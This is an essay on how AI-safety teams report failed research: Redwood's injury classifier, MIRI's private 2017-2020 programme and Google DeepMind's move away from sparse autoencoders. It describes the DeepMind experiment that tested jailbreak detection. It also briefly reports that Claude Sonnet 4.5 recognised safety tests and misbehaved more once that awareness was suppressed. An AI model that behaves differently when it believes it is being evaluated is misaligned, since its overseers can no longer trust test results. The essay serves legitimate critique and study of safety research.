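Some of the language in the September post still describes the project favorably. In it, dmz wrote that the project had "value as a learning experience", though it had produced much less progress on alignment than the team had hoped. In many retrospectives a phrase like this would replace the result, a type of spin in which authors switch to an easier objective. Here dmz gives the result first, and the lessons are specific enough that another team could use them, for example by training on the worst failures and updating its model more often. The claim to have learned "a lot about how to run this kind of research project" is vaguer and less useful to readers.

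The team's statement that it had not demonstrated a negative result is harder to judge. The team argued that poor choices in training could explain the failure, so the project had not shown that adversarial training doesn't work. This reasoning is sound, but almost every research project contains mistakes, and a team that can always blame execution will never have to give up a method. The team partly dealt with this problem in the September post by conceding that nobody should expect to get robustness "easily", meaning while making lots of mistakes. That is a modest negative result, and it would have been fairer to call it one.

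The team also remained excited about adversarial training as one of the most promising approaches. This was a forecast, and readers could see that it did not rest on the project's results. But the team gave no probability of success in the post and did not say what would change its mind, which made it hard to hold the team to the forecast.

The section headed "Our attack tools seem strong" is a less obvious case. The measured speed-up was a factor of two. The team guessed that it would be "much bigger" for severe failures, because Thomas's example would have been so laborious to write by hand. The guess is plausible and clearly labelled as one. But the earlier tenfold figure was also a plausible guess from very little data, and when the measured speed-up was lower, the team suggested another advantage it had not measured.

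Nathan Helm-Burger commented that the correction might be unfair to what the team had accomplished, since an unfinished task is not necessarily a failed one. The post does overcorrect in one place. dmz wrote that adversarial training "didn't reduce the random failure rate", but the classifiers compared had only two misses each, too few to rule out a reduction. The error is small because the paper also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, which produced more misses, and again found no meaningful difference.

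The softer wording seems mostly justified, because it doesn't obscure any numbers and the worst results are easier to find than the reassurances.

### What happened to the research

Redwood continued working on adversarial training but switched from stories to simple tasks on which a computer could check for failures automatically, so nobody had to wait for contractors. Among other things, the team wanted to know whether training on weak attacks protects a model against strong ones. When a reader asked why the injury project was over if the team had so many ideas for improving it, Ziegler replied that the changes would basically mean starting from scratch and that the team could learn faster in simpler settings.

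Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley who advised on the follow-up work, wrote in a 2023 comment that the team tried several simpler settings, made less progress than it wanted over several months, and stopped. He thought it should have been able to decide to stop after one or two months. Some of the delay came from not knowing the existing research well enough, and at one point the team spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a version of a standard problem.

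NeurIPS accepted the injury paper, and Steinhardt noted that this made the project a success by academic standards. The reviewers seem to have liked the use of human judgement to define a catastrophe more than the attempt to withstand any possible attack, which Redwood mostly cared about. A reader who saw only the publication record would not have known that the team considered its results weak.

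### A critique from outside, and a defence

Steinhardt was responding to a long critique of Redwood that anonymous contributors had posted on the EA Forum in March 2023, after showing Redwood a draft. The critics counted about $21 million in funding, roughly $14 million of it for Redwood's own operations, and found the research underwhelming for the money. They also objected to the work culture, close ties with the main funder and a shortage of senior machine-learning researchers. In a later comment, they estimated that Redwood could have produced the same research over two years for $4 million to $8 million.

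The critics used the injury classifier as one of their main examples, quoting Redwood's own admission in the September post of how far the project had fallen short. They called the failure "wholly unsurprising" because hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect models against adversarial inputs, with little success. On one standard image benchmark, the best defended models were still right less than half the time when an attacker made barely visible changes to the images. Redwood had taken on an even harder problem, in which the attacker could change anything. The critics thought that a more thorough literature review and conversations with specialists could have saved a lot of time and money.

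Steinhardt disagreed. He argued that one can tell a convincing story about why any ambitious project was bound to fail, but only after it has failed. He saw research as partly a search for ideas that work even though others expect them to fail, and said people had advised him against many of his most successful projects. He agreed that a random machine-learning researcher would have called Redwood's problem infeasible, but didn't consider that a reason to avoid it. He blamed the failure on execution. He thought the team should have noticed sooner that its particular approach wasn't working, and that it had made things harder by pursuing two ambitious goals at once: resistance to unlimited attacks and a definition of failure that only humans could apply.

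The critics narrowed the disagreement when they answered that they had not meant to attack the choice of problem and revised the passage to say so. They still held that a team entering a field with many past failures should bring a new idea, and that Redwood might have found one by reading more. Another commenter questioned the critics' comparison with image models and suggested research on deceptive text examples as a better match, and someone who had worked on Redwood's classifier agreed.

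Steinhardt is right that hindsight makes it too easy to call the failure predictable. The critics' case would have been stronger if they could have named someone who predicted the outcome before the project began. But the long record of failed attempts is also evidence, and anyone could have consulted it in advance. Steinhardt was also an adviser to Redwood, so he was not a neutral judge. The September post partly supports his diagnosis, since it lists several avoidable mistakes in execution, though that list was the team's speculation about its own failure.

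The follow-up work is a better test of the disagreement because its simpler tasks involved neither slow contractors nor a fuzzy definition of injury. The team still got less than it wanted, which suggests that the problem itself was hard and that better execution alone might not have rescued the original project. But Steinhardt attributes part of the slow progress to unfamiliarity with earlier research, which was largely the critics' complaint. He thought Redwood had since come to take related work more seriously and would be faster a second time.

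## Pivot narratives, and MIRI's account of its 2017-2020 research

A pivot narrative presents a failed line of work mainly as a step towards the next one. The facts that dmz reported about Redwood's injury classifier would also fit this more flattering kind of account, in which Redwood learned from the project to prefer tasks that a computer can check, this lesson shaped the follow-up experiments, and the project was a valuable first stage. Each sentence could be true, but readers would learn a lot about Redwood's plans and almost nothing about how badly the classifier had performed.

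### The pivot and the story told about it

A pivot is a change of research direction by a team that continues to exist, and it is often the right decision. A team can report its results when it announces a pivot, as Google DeepMind researchers did when they turned away from a method for studying the internals of language models. A reader can therefore object to a pivot narrative while agreeing that the team was right to change direction.

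The word "pivot" comes from start-ups. Eric Ries, who popularized it in his 2011 book *The Lean Startup*, defined it as "a structured course correction designed to test a new fundamental hypothesis". This definition assumes that the people pivoting have learned something and are about to run a test, but a team that has run out of ideas can use the same word. *Pivoting in Business and Entrepreneurship*, a review of 66 academic articles, found that researchers applied the term to anything from a minor product update to a complete change of identity. It also found that 22 of the articles treated pivoting as a "narrative device", a way for founders to explain a change and make it seem legitimate.

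Changes of direction tend to be messier than the stories about them. Kirtley and O'Mahony (2023), in *Explaining when and how entrepreneurial firms decide to make strategic change*, followed seven young energy and clean-technology firms through 93 decisions where they might have changed strategy. Pivots built up gradually, as firms dropped some parts of their strategy and added others. Founders changed a strategy only after new information had contradicted or expanded their beliefs, so a founder who claims to have learned something before a pivot is probably right, though the information didn't have to come from the work that failed.

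Gradual change also makes it easy to abandon a project silently, without publishing any account of what happened. A team can do this without deciding to hide anything. If it moves one researcher to other work in March and lets an experiment lapse in June, there may never be a clear end point that prompts someone to write a post-mortem. Outsiders may notice only that a promised paper never came. Silent abandonment is usually worse for readers than a pivot narrative, since even a very flattering account tells them that the work has stopped.

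A team can also redefine its goal after the fact, claiming that it was aiming at something else all along. In a pivot narrative, the team at least concedes that it missed the old goal. *How to tell the story when you redesign your business* (McDonald and Bremner, 2020), a magazine article, offers the explorer Roald Amundsen as a model. Amundsen raised money for an expedition to the North Pole, heard that two Americans had got there first, and headed for the South Pole instead. He told Norwegians that the mission had been scientific discovery from the beginning. The article also praises Netflix, whose founder started out with the broad purpose of offering the best home viewing and could therefore switch from posting DVDs to streaming without contradicting himself. Readers can check whether a team stated its broad purpose before the change. As McDonald and Bremner tell it, Netflix had done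 so, while Amundsen brought up scientific discovery after his first plan had collapsed.

### How founders explain a change to their backers

McDonald and Bremner wrote for managers and are open about the purpose of their advice. A change of direction implies that the original plan was flawed, and backers may punish the founders for it. McDonald and Bremner therefore recommend that founders pitch a broad ambition at the start, stress continuity when the plan changes, and show humility and remorse afterwards. Broad ambitions help because audiences can read what they like into them, as voters do with a politician who takes ambiguous positions.

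In *Pivoting Isn't Enough?*, McDonald and Gao (2019) compared several financial-technology start-ups that made similar changes and ended up with comparable products, but handled their audiences very differently. Similar events could therefore support quite different stories. McDonald and Gao proposed a series of stratagems that may let founders change strategy "while portraying faithfulness to enduring aims". Comparing a few companies can suggest that these stratagems work, but it can't rule out that the better storytellers were also better managers.

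This is reasonable advice for a company selling suitcases or films. In research, pitching a broad ambition does damage, because no one can show that a team has missed its aim if its only stated aim is to "make AI safe". The call for humility is more useful when it comes with facts. McDonald and Bremner's example is Glitch, an online game whose makers turned its messaging tool into the workplace software Slack. When the makers closed the game, they apologised, admitted that it had not attracted enough players, and explained how to get refunds. That information was useful to players whether or not the apology helped the company's image.

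*The Art of the Pivot* (Hampel, Tracey and Weber, 2020) is the most detailed study of how backers react. It follows the Impossible Project, a company that had bought Polaroid's old equipment and was trying to make instant film again. Enthusiasts kept the company going by buying film, testing it and promoting it online. But there were too few of them to make it profitable, and in 2013 it turned to the mass market with products such as a device that printed iPhone pictures on instant film. The researchers interviewed 40 employees and retailers and 34 members of the user community, and Hampel spent eight weeks at the head office as an unpaid intern.

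Some of the enthusiasts felt betrayed, attacked the company online and boycotted its film. Staff responded by publicly describing problems with the chemistry and writing on the company's blog that its margins did not cover its fixed costs. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a company under attack to show its strengths. Most of the attackers calmed down and drifted away, though none resumed their support. Customers who had been more anxious than angry responded better to what the researchers call "mythologizing", in which the company celebrated the magic of instant film and the scale of its own efforts, and some of them came back.

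Hampel and colleagues studied one company, and the film was improving in the same years. Several former attackers mentioned the better film when they explained why they had changed their minds, so the disclosures may account for only part of the change. The customers could also load a camera and check the company's account of its progress for themselves, an advantage that readers of research retrospectives usually lack.

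Timing affects how backers see a pivot too. In *Aggressive Pivots and Entrepreneurial Skill*, Li and Szydlowski (2025) model investors who learn about a project partly from when the entrepreneur changes course. In the outcomes they describe, highly skilled entrepreneurs pivot early, and early pivots go with a better chance of success and better funding terms afterwards. The result is theoretical, but it suggests why a team might want its change of direction to look prompt. To check whether it was prompt, a reader needs to know when the doubts began and when the work stopped.

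### The argument inside a pivot narrative

Pivot narratives rarely spell out their argument. Written out in full, it would go roughly like this:

1. The work failed to reach its goal.
2. The work taught us X.
3. X led us to the new plan.
4. So the work was worth doing.

The first step is often true but vague. "The approach didn't scale as we had hoped" could describe a method that reached 90% of its target or one that never worked. The later steps depend on the size of the failure, because the lessons of a near miss differ from those of a complete failure.

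With the second step, a reader should ask whether X was already known. Redwood's critics complained that it was. Their complaint is strong against the lesson that robustness is hard, which the team could have found in the literature. It is much weaker against the lesson about how to instruct contractors, which Redwood probably had to learn by running a project. Specific lessons are usually less likely than general ones to be known already, and they are also more useful to the next team.

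A team may have been able to learn even a new lesson for less money. Suppose a team spends $3 million and learns that its human raters disagree too often for the method to work. If a $200,000 pilot would have shown the same thing, the lesson justifies at most $200,000 of the spending (or slightly more, if the full project delivered it sooner). The other $2.8 million needs a different justification. In a pivot narrative, the team typically credits the project with the full value of the lesson, as though it could not have learned it any other way.

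The third step is a causal claim, and the test is whether the team would have adopted the new plan anyway. A rival lab may have published a better method, a funder may have lost interest, or the lead researcher may have left. If other groups reached the same plan without the same failure, X probably didn't cause the change. The firms Kirtley and O'Mahony studied changed course in response to new information, whatever its source, and a research team that writes its history afterwards can easily credit its own project with an insight that came from somewhere else.

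The conclusion doesn't follow even if the first three steps are true, because they don't compare the value of the lesson with the resources spent on the work. The new plan is normally untested when the retrospective appears, so the old project's claimed value depends on a success that hasn't happened yet. If the new plan also fails, the team can write another pivot narrative that presents both failures as steps towards a third plan.

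A failed project can still have been worth doing. If a project has a one-in-ten chance of solving an important problem, it may deserve $3 million even though it will most likely teach nobody anything. Steinhardt defended Redwood's ambition along these lines. This defence is better than a pivot narrative because it relies on what the team could reasonably believe at the start. But it is also harder to make, because the authors should be able to show what odds they gave and why.

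### What MIRI hoped for in 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is a hard example to classify. Its leaders plainly called their main research programme a failure, but outsiders had little way to find out what had gone wrong.

MIRI had worked for years on the mathematics of idealised reasoning, and in 2017 it began a more experimental programme. Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, outlined it in *2018 Update* (2018). Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. The resulting system may work well without anyone understanding how. MIRI wanted an alternative foundation for AI that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start, and would let developers aim a system at a chosen task. Its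 researchers also looked for parts of thinking they could make transparent in this way, and built software to test their intuitions about alignment problems.

Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse a student today, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts.

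Soares acknowledged that deconfusion is hard to measure. For the time being, he wrote, people would have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. He also guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work. But he reported that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon", and that some hoped it might eventually open a way to tackle every basic problem in alignment. The post was partly an appeal for software engineers to join, so these hopes were also a recruitment pitch. The expectations are too vague to serve as a primary outcome, but they are public and dated, so readers can compare the later accounts with them.

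### Three descriptions of one failure

The programme remained MIRI's main effort for about two more years. In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but also disappointment at the concrete results. A year later, *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2020) announced a change of course. Near the top, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote that 2020 had seen "limited progress" in the research the leadership had been most excited about. MIRI's newsletter reported "less concrete progress than we expected" and added that MIRI was scaling the work back. Further down in Bourgon's statement, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed".

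"Limited progress" is the softest of these descriptions, and a reader who stopped there might have pictured a slow year. By "failed", Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep putting their main efforts into it. Their hope depended partly on things outside the project. Soares wrote that they had lost it partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how far off they thought highly capable AI was and how hard they thought alignment would be. If they had come to expect such AI sooner, they might have dropped research that was going exactly to plan. The newsletter's phrase rules this out, because it compares the results with what MIRI had expected, but it doesn't show that the leaders had lost hope.

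Soares said he didn't know whether the research failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was wrong. His uncertainty was reasonable, but other researchers would act very differently depending on the answer. Another team should try again if MIRI carried out a good idea badly, but not if the theory was wrong. A researcher who read the statement in 2020 learned that two people strongly committed to the idea had mostly given up on it, but got hardly any help in deciding whether to pursue something similar.

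By the definition of a pivot narrative, the 2020 statement mostly isn't one. MIRI had no new plan to justify the old work with. Soares described the organisation as regrouping, and Bourgon listed several possible futures without choosing between them. Nobody claimed that the lost years had been worth it. Bourgon reported that some of the staff were leaving, and that others were trying to rescue parts of the research, in which Soares himself still had some hope. MIRI also held no formal fundraiser that winter, although it had spent slightly more than $7.4 million in the year and counted about $6.4 million in support. Bourgon preferred to make the case to donors once the plans were more solid. (MIRI still welcomed donations.)

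One passage does lean towards a pivot narrative. Many of MIRI's researchers had moved into shared houses in the countryside during the pandemic, and Bourgon reported that they had found this surprisingly productive, with faster feedback and "more resulting pivots". The biggest of these pivots, according to the passage, was the move away from the 2017 research. This presents the end of MIRI's largest programme as a sign that the new working arrangements were going well. It may well have been one, since noticing a failing project sooner is an improvement. But a reader who saw only this passage would have got a much more positive impression than Soares gave a few paragraphs earlier.

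MIRI also deserves credit for making a statement at all. The public had seen almost nothing of this research, so MIRI could have abandoned it without comment more easily than most organisations.

### Later comments and the 2024 update

Staff were blunter in forum discussions in 2022. One described the mood as discouraged and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on. Asked about MIRI's organisational plan for solving alignment, the same person said it didn't currently have one. It's hard to see this as reputation management, since such statements are likely to put off donors and job applicants.

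The same staff member also said that, as they understood it, MIRI's research was still producing some results, but too slowly to matter in the time the leaders thought was left. The staff member added that Soares and Yudkowsky had not checked this description of the failure. It makes the loss of hope easier to understand, but it includes no experiment, missed milestone or decision that went wrong, so it doesn't help a reader choose between Soares's three explanations.

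In 2024, Bourgon, by then chief executive, published a strategy update that made policy and public communication MIRI's top priorities, ahead of research. The update includes a short history of MIRI, which began in 2000 by trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, turned to alignment around 2003, and then spent several years building communities. It focused on mathematical research from 2013, and from 2017 to 2020 pursued "a new engineering-heavy set of alignment research directions", before turning to policy. Bourgon lists the failed programme as one phase among several and does not state its result.

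Taken alone, the history would be a good example of a pivot narrative, and of the continuity that McDonald and Bremner recommend. Bourgon links the phases through one constant goal, making the long-term future go well. That goal is so broad that it covers both hurrying towards smarter-than-human AI in 2000 and trying to halt it in 2024, and that no result could show MIRI had missed it.

That judgement is too harsh, given the rest of the update. In the next part, Bourgon quotes Soares's "largely failed" and the explanation that followed it. An organisation that wanted to bury its failure would hardly have repeated the frankest sentence about it three years later. Bourgon also writes that the field, explicitly including MIRI, has made little progress relative to what is needed. The history includes an admission that Yudkowsky was completely wrong to assume, in the early years, that greater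 intelligence would bring greater morality. A footnote mentions a colleague who disagreed with the new strategy and thought MIRI had more to offer in research.

Bourgon also didn't claim that the failed research had led to the new plan. He gave other reasons, including the unexpected abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the public's willingness to take warnings about AI seriously, and the reception of an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*. MIRI had also become less hopeful about technical solutions, presumably in part because of its own experience, but Bourgon was referring to the chance that anyone would find one in time. His account therefore lacks the third step of the pivot argument and the conclusion that the work was worth doing.

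The update has a different weakness. Bourgon quoted the verdict without saying whether MIRI had since ruled out any of the three explanations Soares left open in 2020. MIRI's staff had spent some of the intervening time supporting smaller versions of the same research, so they probably had more evidence by then. If they still didn't know, saying so would have helped.

Readers praised the decision to change direction. One called it "rational, timely, humble, and very useful", and another admired the humility it must have taken for a well-known research organisation to put policy first. Neither asked what had happened in the research. Their praise may be deserved, but we can't use it to judge how well MIRI had explained its failure.

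### Why the research stayed private

The missing explanation goes back to a policy Soares announced in the 2018 post. Most of MIRI's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares gave his reasons two years before there was a failure to hide, so they deserve fair consideration.

One was that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes calculations safer but no faster, so publishing it does no harm. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own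 ideas would resemble, and it couldn't take them back once they were published.

Soares also thought that secrecy helped people think. Researchers who worried about the consequences of an idea had been avoiding whole areas, possibly including the most important ones, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. This rests on the researchers' own impressions. Finally, writing for outsiders takes time, and Soares doubted that many of them would benefit from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

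He said he expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less scientific feedback from outsiders, and would find it harder to raise money because donors couldn't see what they were paying for. But he didn't mention that if the research failed, other researchers couldn't learn from the mistakes and might repeat them. Secrecy may also have made failure more likely. An outside expert might have spotted a flaw in the theory in 2018, or might have had nothing useful to say, and nobody without access to the work can tell which.

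MIRI continued to publish other research, including two new mathematical frameworks in 2020. However, Bourgon warned in that year's statement that the public work was unrepresentative of MIRI's research as a whole, so readers couldn't use it to judge the rest.

The argument from danger is weaker for a failed project than for a promising one. Soares was mainly worried about what would follow from a successful theory, and a theory that didn't work is less likely to help anyone build powerful AI. But MIRI didn't know that the theory was wrong, and some of its staff were still trying to rescue the work. It had a defensible reason to keep the technical details private even after December 2020. (Conjecture also restricted what its researchers could share, for related reasons.)

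Much of what readers needed was not technical, though. MIRI could have published how many people worked on the programme, what they had expected to build by the end of each year, how much of it they built, and when the leaders first had serious doubts. This would have let donors see whether MIRI had stopped promptly or a year late, and let other researchers judge whether poor execution was a likely explanation, without teaching anyone how to build a more capable system.

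For the technical questions, MIRI could have asked a trusted outsider to read the work in confidence and publish only a verdict on which of Soares's three explanations fitted best. The 2018 policy was compatible with this, since Soares had mentioned sharing some findings with other closed research groups. Readers would still have needed some trust in the verdict, but they would not have had to rely entirely on the people whose project had failed.

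## Google DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders: a pivot with the results attached

MIRI gave readers its conclusion without the research behind it. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did nearly the opposite when it changed direction in 2025. In March it published a failed experiment, including its prediction and the scores that contradicted that prediction. It announced a "strategic pivot" only in December. Other researchers could therefore check the team's reasoning as well as its results, and one argued that the team had blamed the failure on the wrong thing.

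### Splitting a model's activity into concepts

Interpretability researchers try to explain what an AI model does by studying its internals. As a language model processes text, each of its artificial neurons takes a numerical value, called an activation. Researchers can record these activations but have found them hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept and reusing each neuron in many combinations.

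A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second neural network meant to separate these combinations. It converts the activations into a much longer list of units, called latents, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. It is trained to do this accurately while keeping only a few latents active at a time, hence "sparse". Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but work out afterwards what a latent stands for by reading the passages that activate it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes an early success in which a combination of neurons seemed to represent God in a deliberately simple model with 512 neurons.

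Many researchers hoped that the latents would be the concepts the model really uses. If so, they might be able to check which latents were active to see whether a model was planning to deceive someone. But there is no known list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents against, so it was unclear how well SAEs worked.

A linear probe is much simpler than an SAE, and Astral Codex Ten's guide calls linear probes "the dumbest possible technique". A researcher collects activations from two labelled groups of text, such as harmful and harmless requests, and a program finds the weighted sum of neuron values that best separates them. The probe can detect only what the researcher thought to look for, whereas an SAE might reveal something unexpected.

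### A prediction that failed

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible that simpler methods did not. They tested this on the task of recognising harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests with a jailbreak (text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training).

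The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every neuron, so it may rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, such as punctuation, that don't help on other prompts. A classifier that can use only a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this.

Smith and colleagues trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to harmful requests and turned harmful-looking text into innocent requests, for example by asking the model only to count the words. Two of the jailbreaks and two of the innocent rewrites appeared only in the test prompts. The scores below are AUROC values, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

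| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Did not fit even the training prompts | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse |
| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by the SAE | About 0.002 below the ordinary probe | 0.04 to 0.05 below the ordinary probe |

The SAE classifiers did worst where the team had expected them to do best. After disappointing early results, Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chatbot conversation, so they trained them on more, but this closed only about half the gap. The extra training makes the negative result more convincing, because the SAEs still fell short after an attempt to improve them. Changing the method after seeing the scores would be a reason for suspicion if it had made their favoured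 technique succeed.

The team reported one success with SAEs. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions while the harmful requests were all instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The team removed such clues before making the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. It acknowledged that this slightly "stacks the deck against SAEs", which gave readers a reason to think better of SAEs than the scores suggested. It also said that another group had found similar clues with simpler methods, which made the success less impressive.

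The summary at the top of the post is more negative than the detailed results. Probes on rebuilt activations are "significantly worse" than ordinary ones in the summary, but "slightly worse" in the body. In the summary, single latents did much worse than the linear probe, but in the body, the best one came close in some cases after the extra training. Boutron's team found the reverse in medical trials, where conclusions tended to be more positive than results. An overly negative summary is less self-serving, but it still gives a slightly distorted picture to someone who reads only that part.

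The team lowered the priority of SAE research for the time being. It called the experiment's results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own" and also cited other groups' negative results on related tasks. It speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, though it did not call them useless. It said it might return to them if it saw a particularly important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the method's core problems. This is more specific than the Redwood team's statement that it remained excited about adversarial training.

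### What exactly had failed?

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, wrote on X that researchers originally hoped SAEs would represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely, and that his team had tested those hopes. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed and thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even if an SAE split every activation into understandable concepts with nothing missing, a classifier built on a few of them might not handle unfamiliar prompts much better than a linear probe.

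Suppose, for example, that harmful intent depends a little on each of hundreds of concepts, such as weapons, urgency, tone and the plausibility of the user's excuse. Even if a perfect SAE identified all of them, a classifier limited to twenty would do badly. A linear probe could use the whole mixture and do better. We could conclude from this that harmful intent is not a simple concept, but we would learn nothing about the quality of the SAE.

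Marks thought the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small set of sensible concepts. He had never found the arguments for that idea very strong. He took its failure to show a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect it to help.

Marks applied the same reasoning to other cases where SAEs lost. If a method that involves no understanding of the model beats an SAE, he argued, the task needed less interpretability than people had assumed. He counted linear probes as such a method when researchers use them only to classify. He had also used SAE latents himself to stop a classifier from relying on gender. When it later emerged that deleting gendered words also did well on that task, he became less confident that his method would work on harder ones.

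The disagreement affects what other researchers should do next. If the problem was the SAEs themselves, a better SAE or a different interpretability tool might succeed. If Marks is right, a better SAE might still do worse in this comparison, and other interpretability tools could well do worse too.

Nanda replied that this experiment alone had not changed his mind so drastically. Several attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks had failed, flaws such as missing concepts kept surfacing, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. He admitted that it was awkward to present his change of mind together with research that was only one factor in it, and added that his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. He still counted it against SAEs, because people need to detect harmful intent, and a tool that can't compete at detecting it is less useful whatever the reason.

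This defends the decision well, but the diagnosis less well. A team can reasonably stop investing in a tool that keeps performing worse than one that takes fewer resources, even if the team doesn't know why. Marks accepted that flaws in the SAEs themselves should count against them. He also conceded that many people had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of how a model works, and that they probably did have a lot to reconsider.

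The post also already contained part of Marks's objection. Smith and colleagues listed several possible explanations, including that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. They wrote that they were now much more confused about whether even an ideal SAE should have won. But this discussion comes far into a long post, after a title and summary that present the result as a failure of SAEs.

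The best evidence against SAEs specifically is in the last row of the table. Marks limited his objection to classifiers that can use only a few latents. The probe on rebuilt activations had no such limit and still did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE must have lost some relevant information. But the loss was modest and wouldn't by itself justify giving up on the method.

The March post is candid, but it may still have blamed the wrong cause. A team can report every score without knowing why the scores were bad. The team's explanation therefore needs separate evidence, though readers who admire its openness may be inclined to accept it. The openness did let Marks make his case from what the team had published, which nobody could have done with MIRI's private research.

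### The "strategic pivot" of December 2025

Nanda's public statements grew more pessimistic over the following months. In September 2025, Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and would work on specific safety problems. Each project would need a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for a future one, and researchers would try the simplest methods first.

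In a case study of its SAE work, the team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors". It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of latents. A perfect score would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable, so the team improved its scores without being able to say how much the improvements mattered. It felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make models readable.

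This admission is specific, and readers can check it. Kramár, a member of the team, lists posts on two new SAE designs among his earlier work. Even the March post, alongside its negative results, described a change to one of those designs and judged it partly by reconstruction accuracy. The admission also makes the team's own earlier papers look less valuable. But the team didn't estimate how much time or money the errors had wasted, and wrote only that progress had been "much slower" than it could have been.

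The team admitted that working without proxy tasks had been a mistake, and the new approach it recommended would fix that mistake by using them. The admission may still be true, since people do change their methods because of their mistakes. But an admission that also supports the next plan is weaker evidence of candour than one that supports no plan, such as an admission that the team had chosen the wrong people or ignored a warning.

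The team gave several reasons for changing course. AI models had begun to behave in ways more relevant to safety, such as recognising when someone was testing them. Progress on ambitious interpretability had been disappointing, both in the team's own work and elsewhere. Existing techniques also struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. The team now thought the strongest argument was that the new approach seemed likely to have more impact. It therefore did not claim, as a pivot narrative typically would, that the old work had been worthwhile because it led to the new plan. It also credited other researchers with helping it reach these conclusions, and thanked Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March post, for being right about many of them well before the rest of the team.

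But the post shares some features with a pivot narrative. The team wrote that its new approach had "already shown itself to be more promising", and its main example came from another company. Anthropic had found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of certain safety tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations to suppress this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They used a direction in the activations derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

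This impressive use of a simple method supports the team's case against complicated ones, but it supports the emphasis on proxy tasks less well. Google DeepMind reported that Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic group, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The team deserves credit for including this, since it weakens the example.

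The team also urged other researchers, in universities as well as companies, to follow its lead, writing, "We call on people to join us." It softened this in several places, describing ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and saying that such work should not stop. But advice to a whole field needs more support than a decision about one team. It depends partly on whether too many people are pursuing the ambitious approach, which the team admitted was "pretty hard to tell". If the team misread the SAE results, a change of direction across the field would also do more harm than its own, because it could leave a promising approach with hardly anyone working on it, rather than just wasting some of one team's time.

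### "Most people pivot quietly"

In the comments, a longtime interpretability sceptic thanked Nanda for writing the post and added, "Most people pivot quietly." The praise is fair, since the team could have dropped its SAE work without saying so.

The same commenter called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's habit of worshipping geniuses. This is a stronger version of the complaint Redwood's critics made, because the commenter had left interpretability out of a public list of unsolved safety problems in 2021 and had published criticisms of it before the pivot. Still, SAEs for language models became popular only in 2023, so the 2021 list can't have predicted their particular failure, and someone who doubts a whole field will usually be right about some of its projects.

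Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected to the new plan itself. He argued that asking how each project will reduce risk within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them. More broadly, Ngo had the impression that much of the field had "given up" on solving alignment. Shah replied that some people simply believe they can reduce risk substantially through incremental work, and that most progress happens this way.

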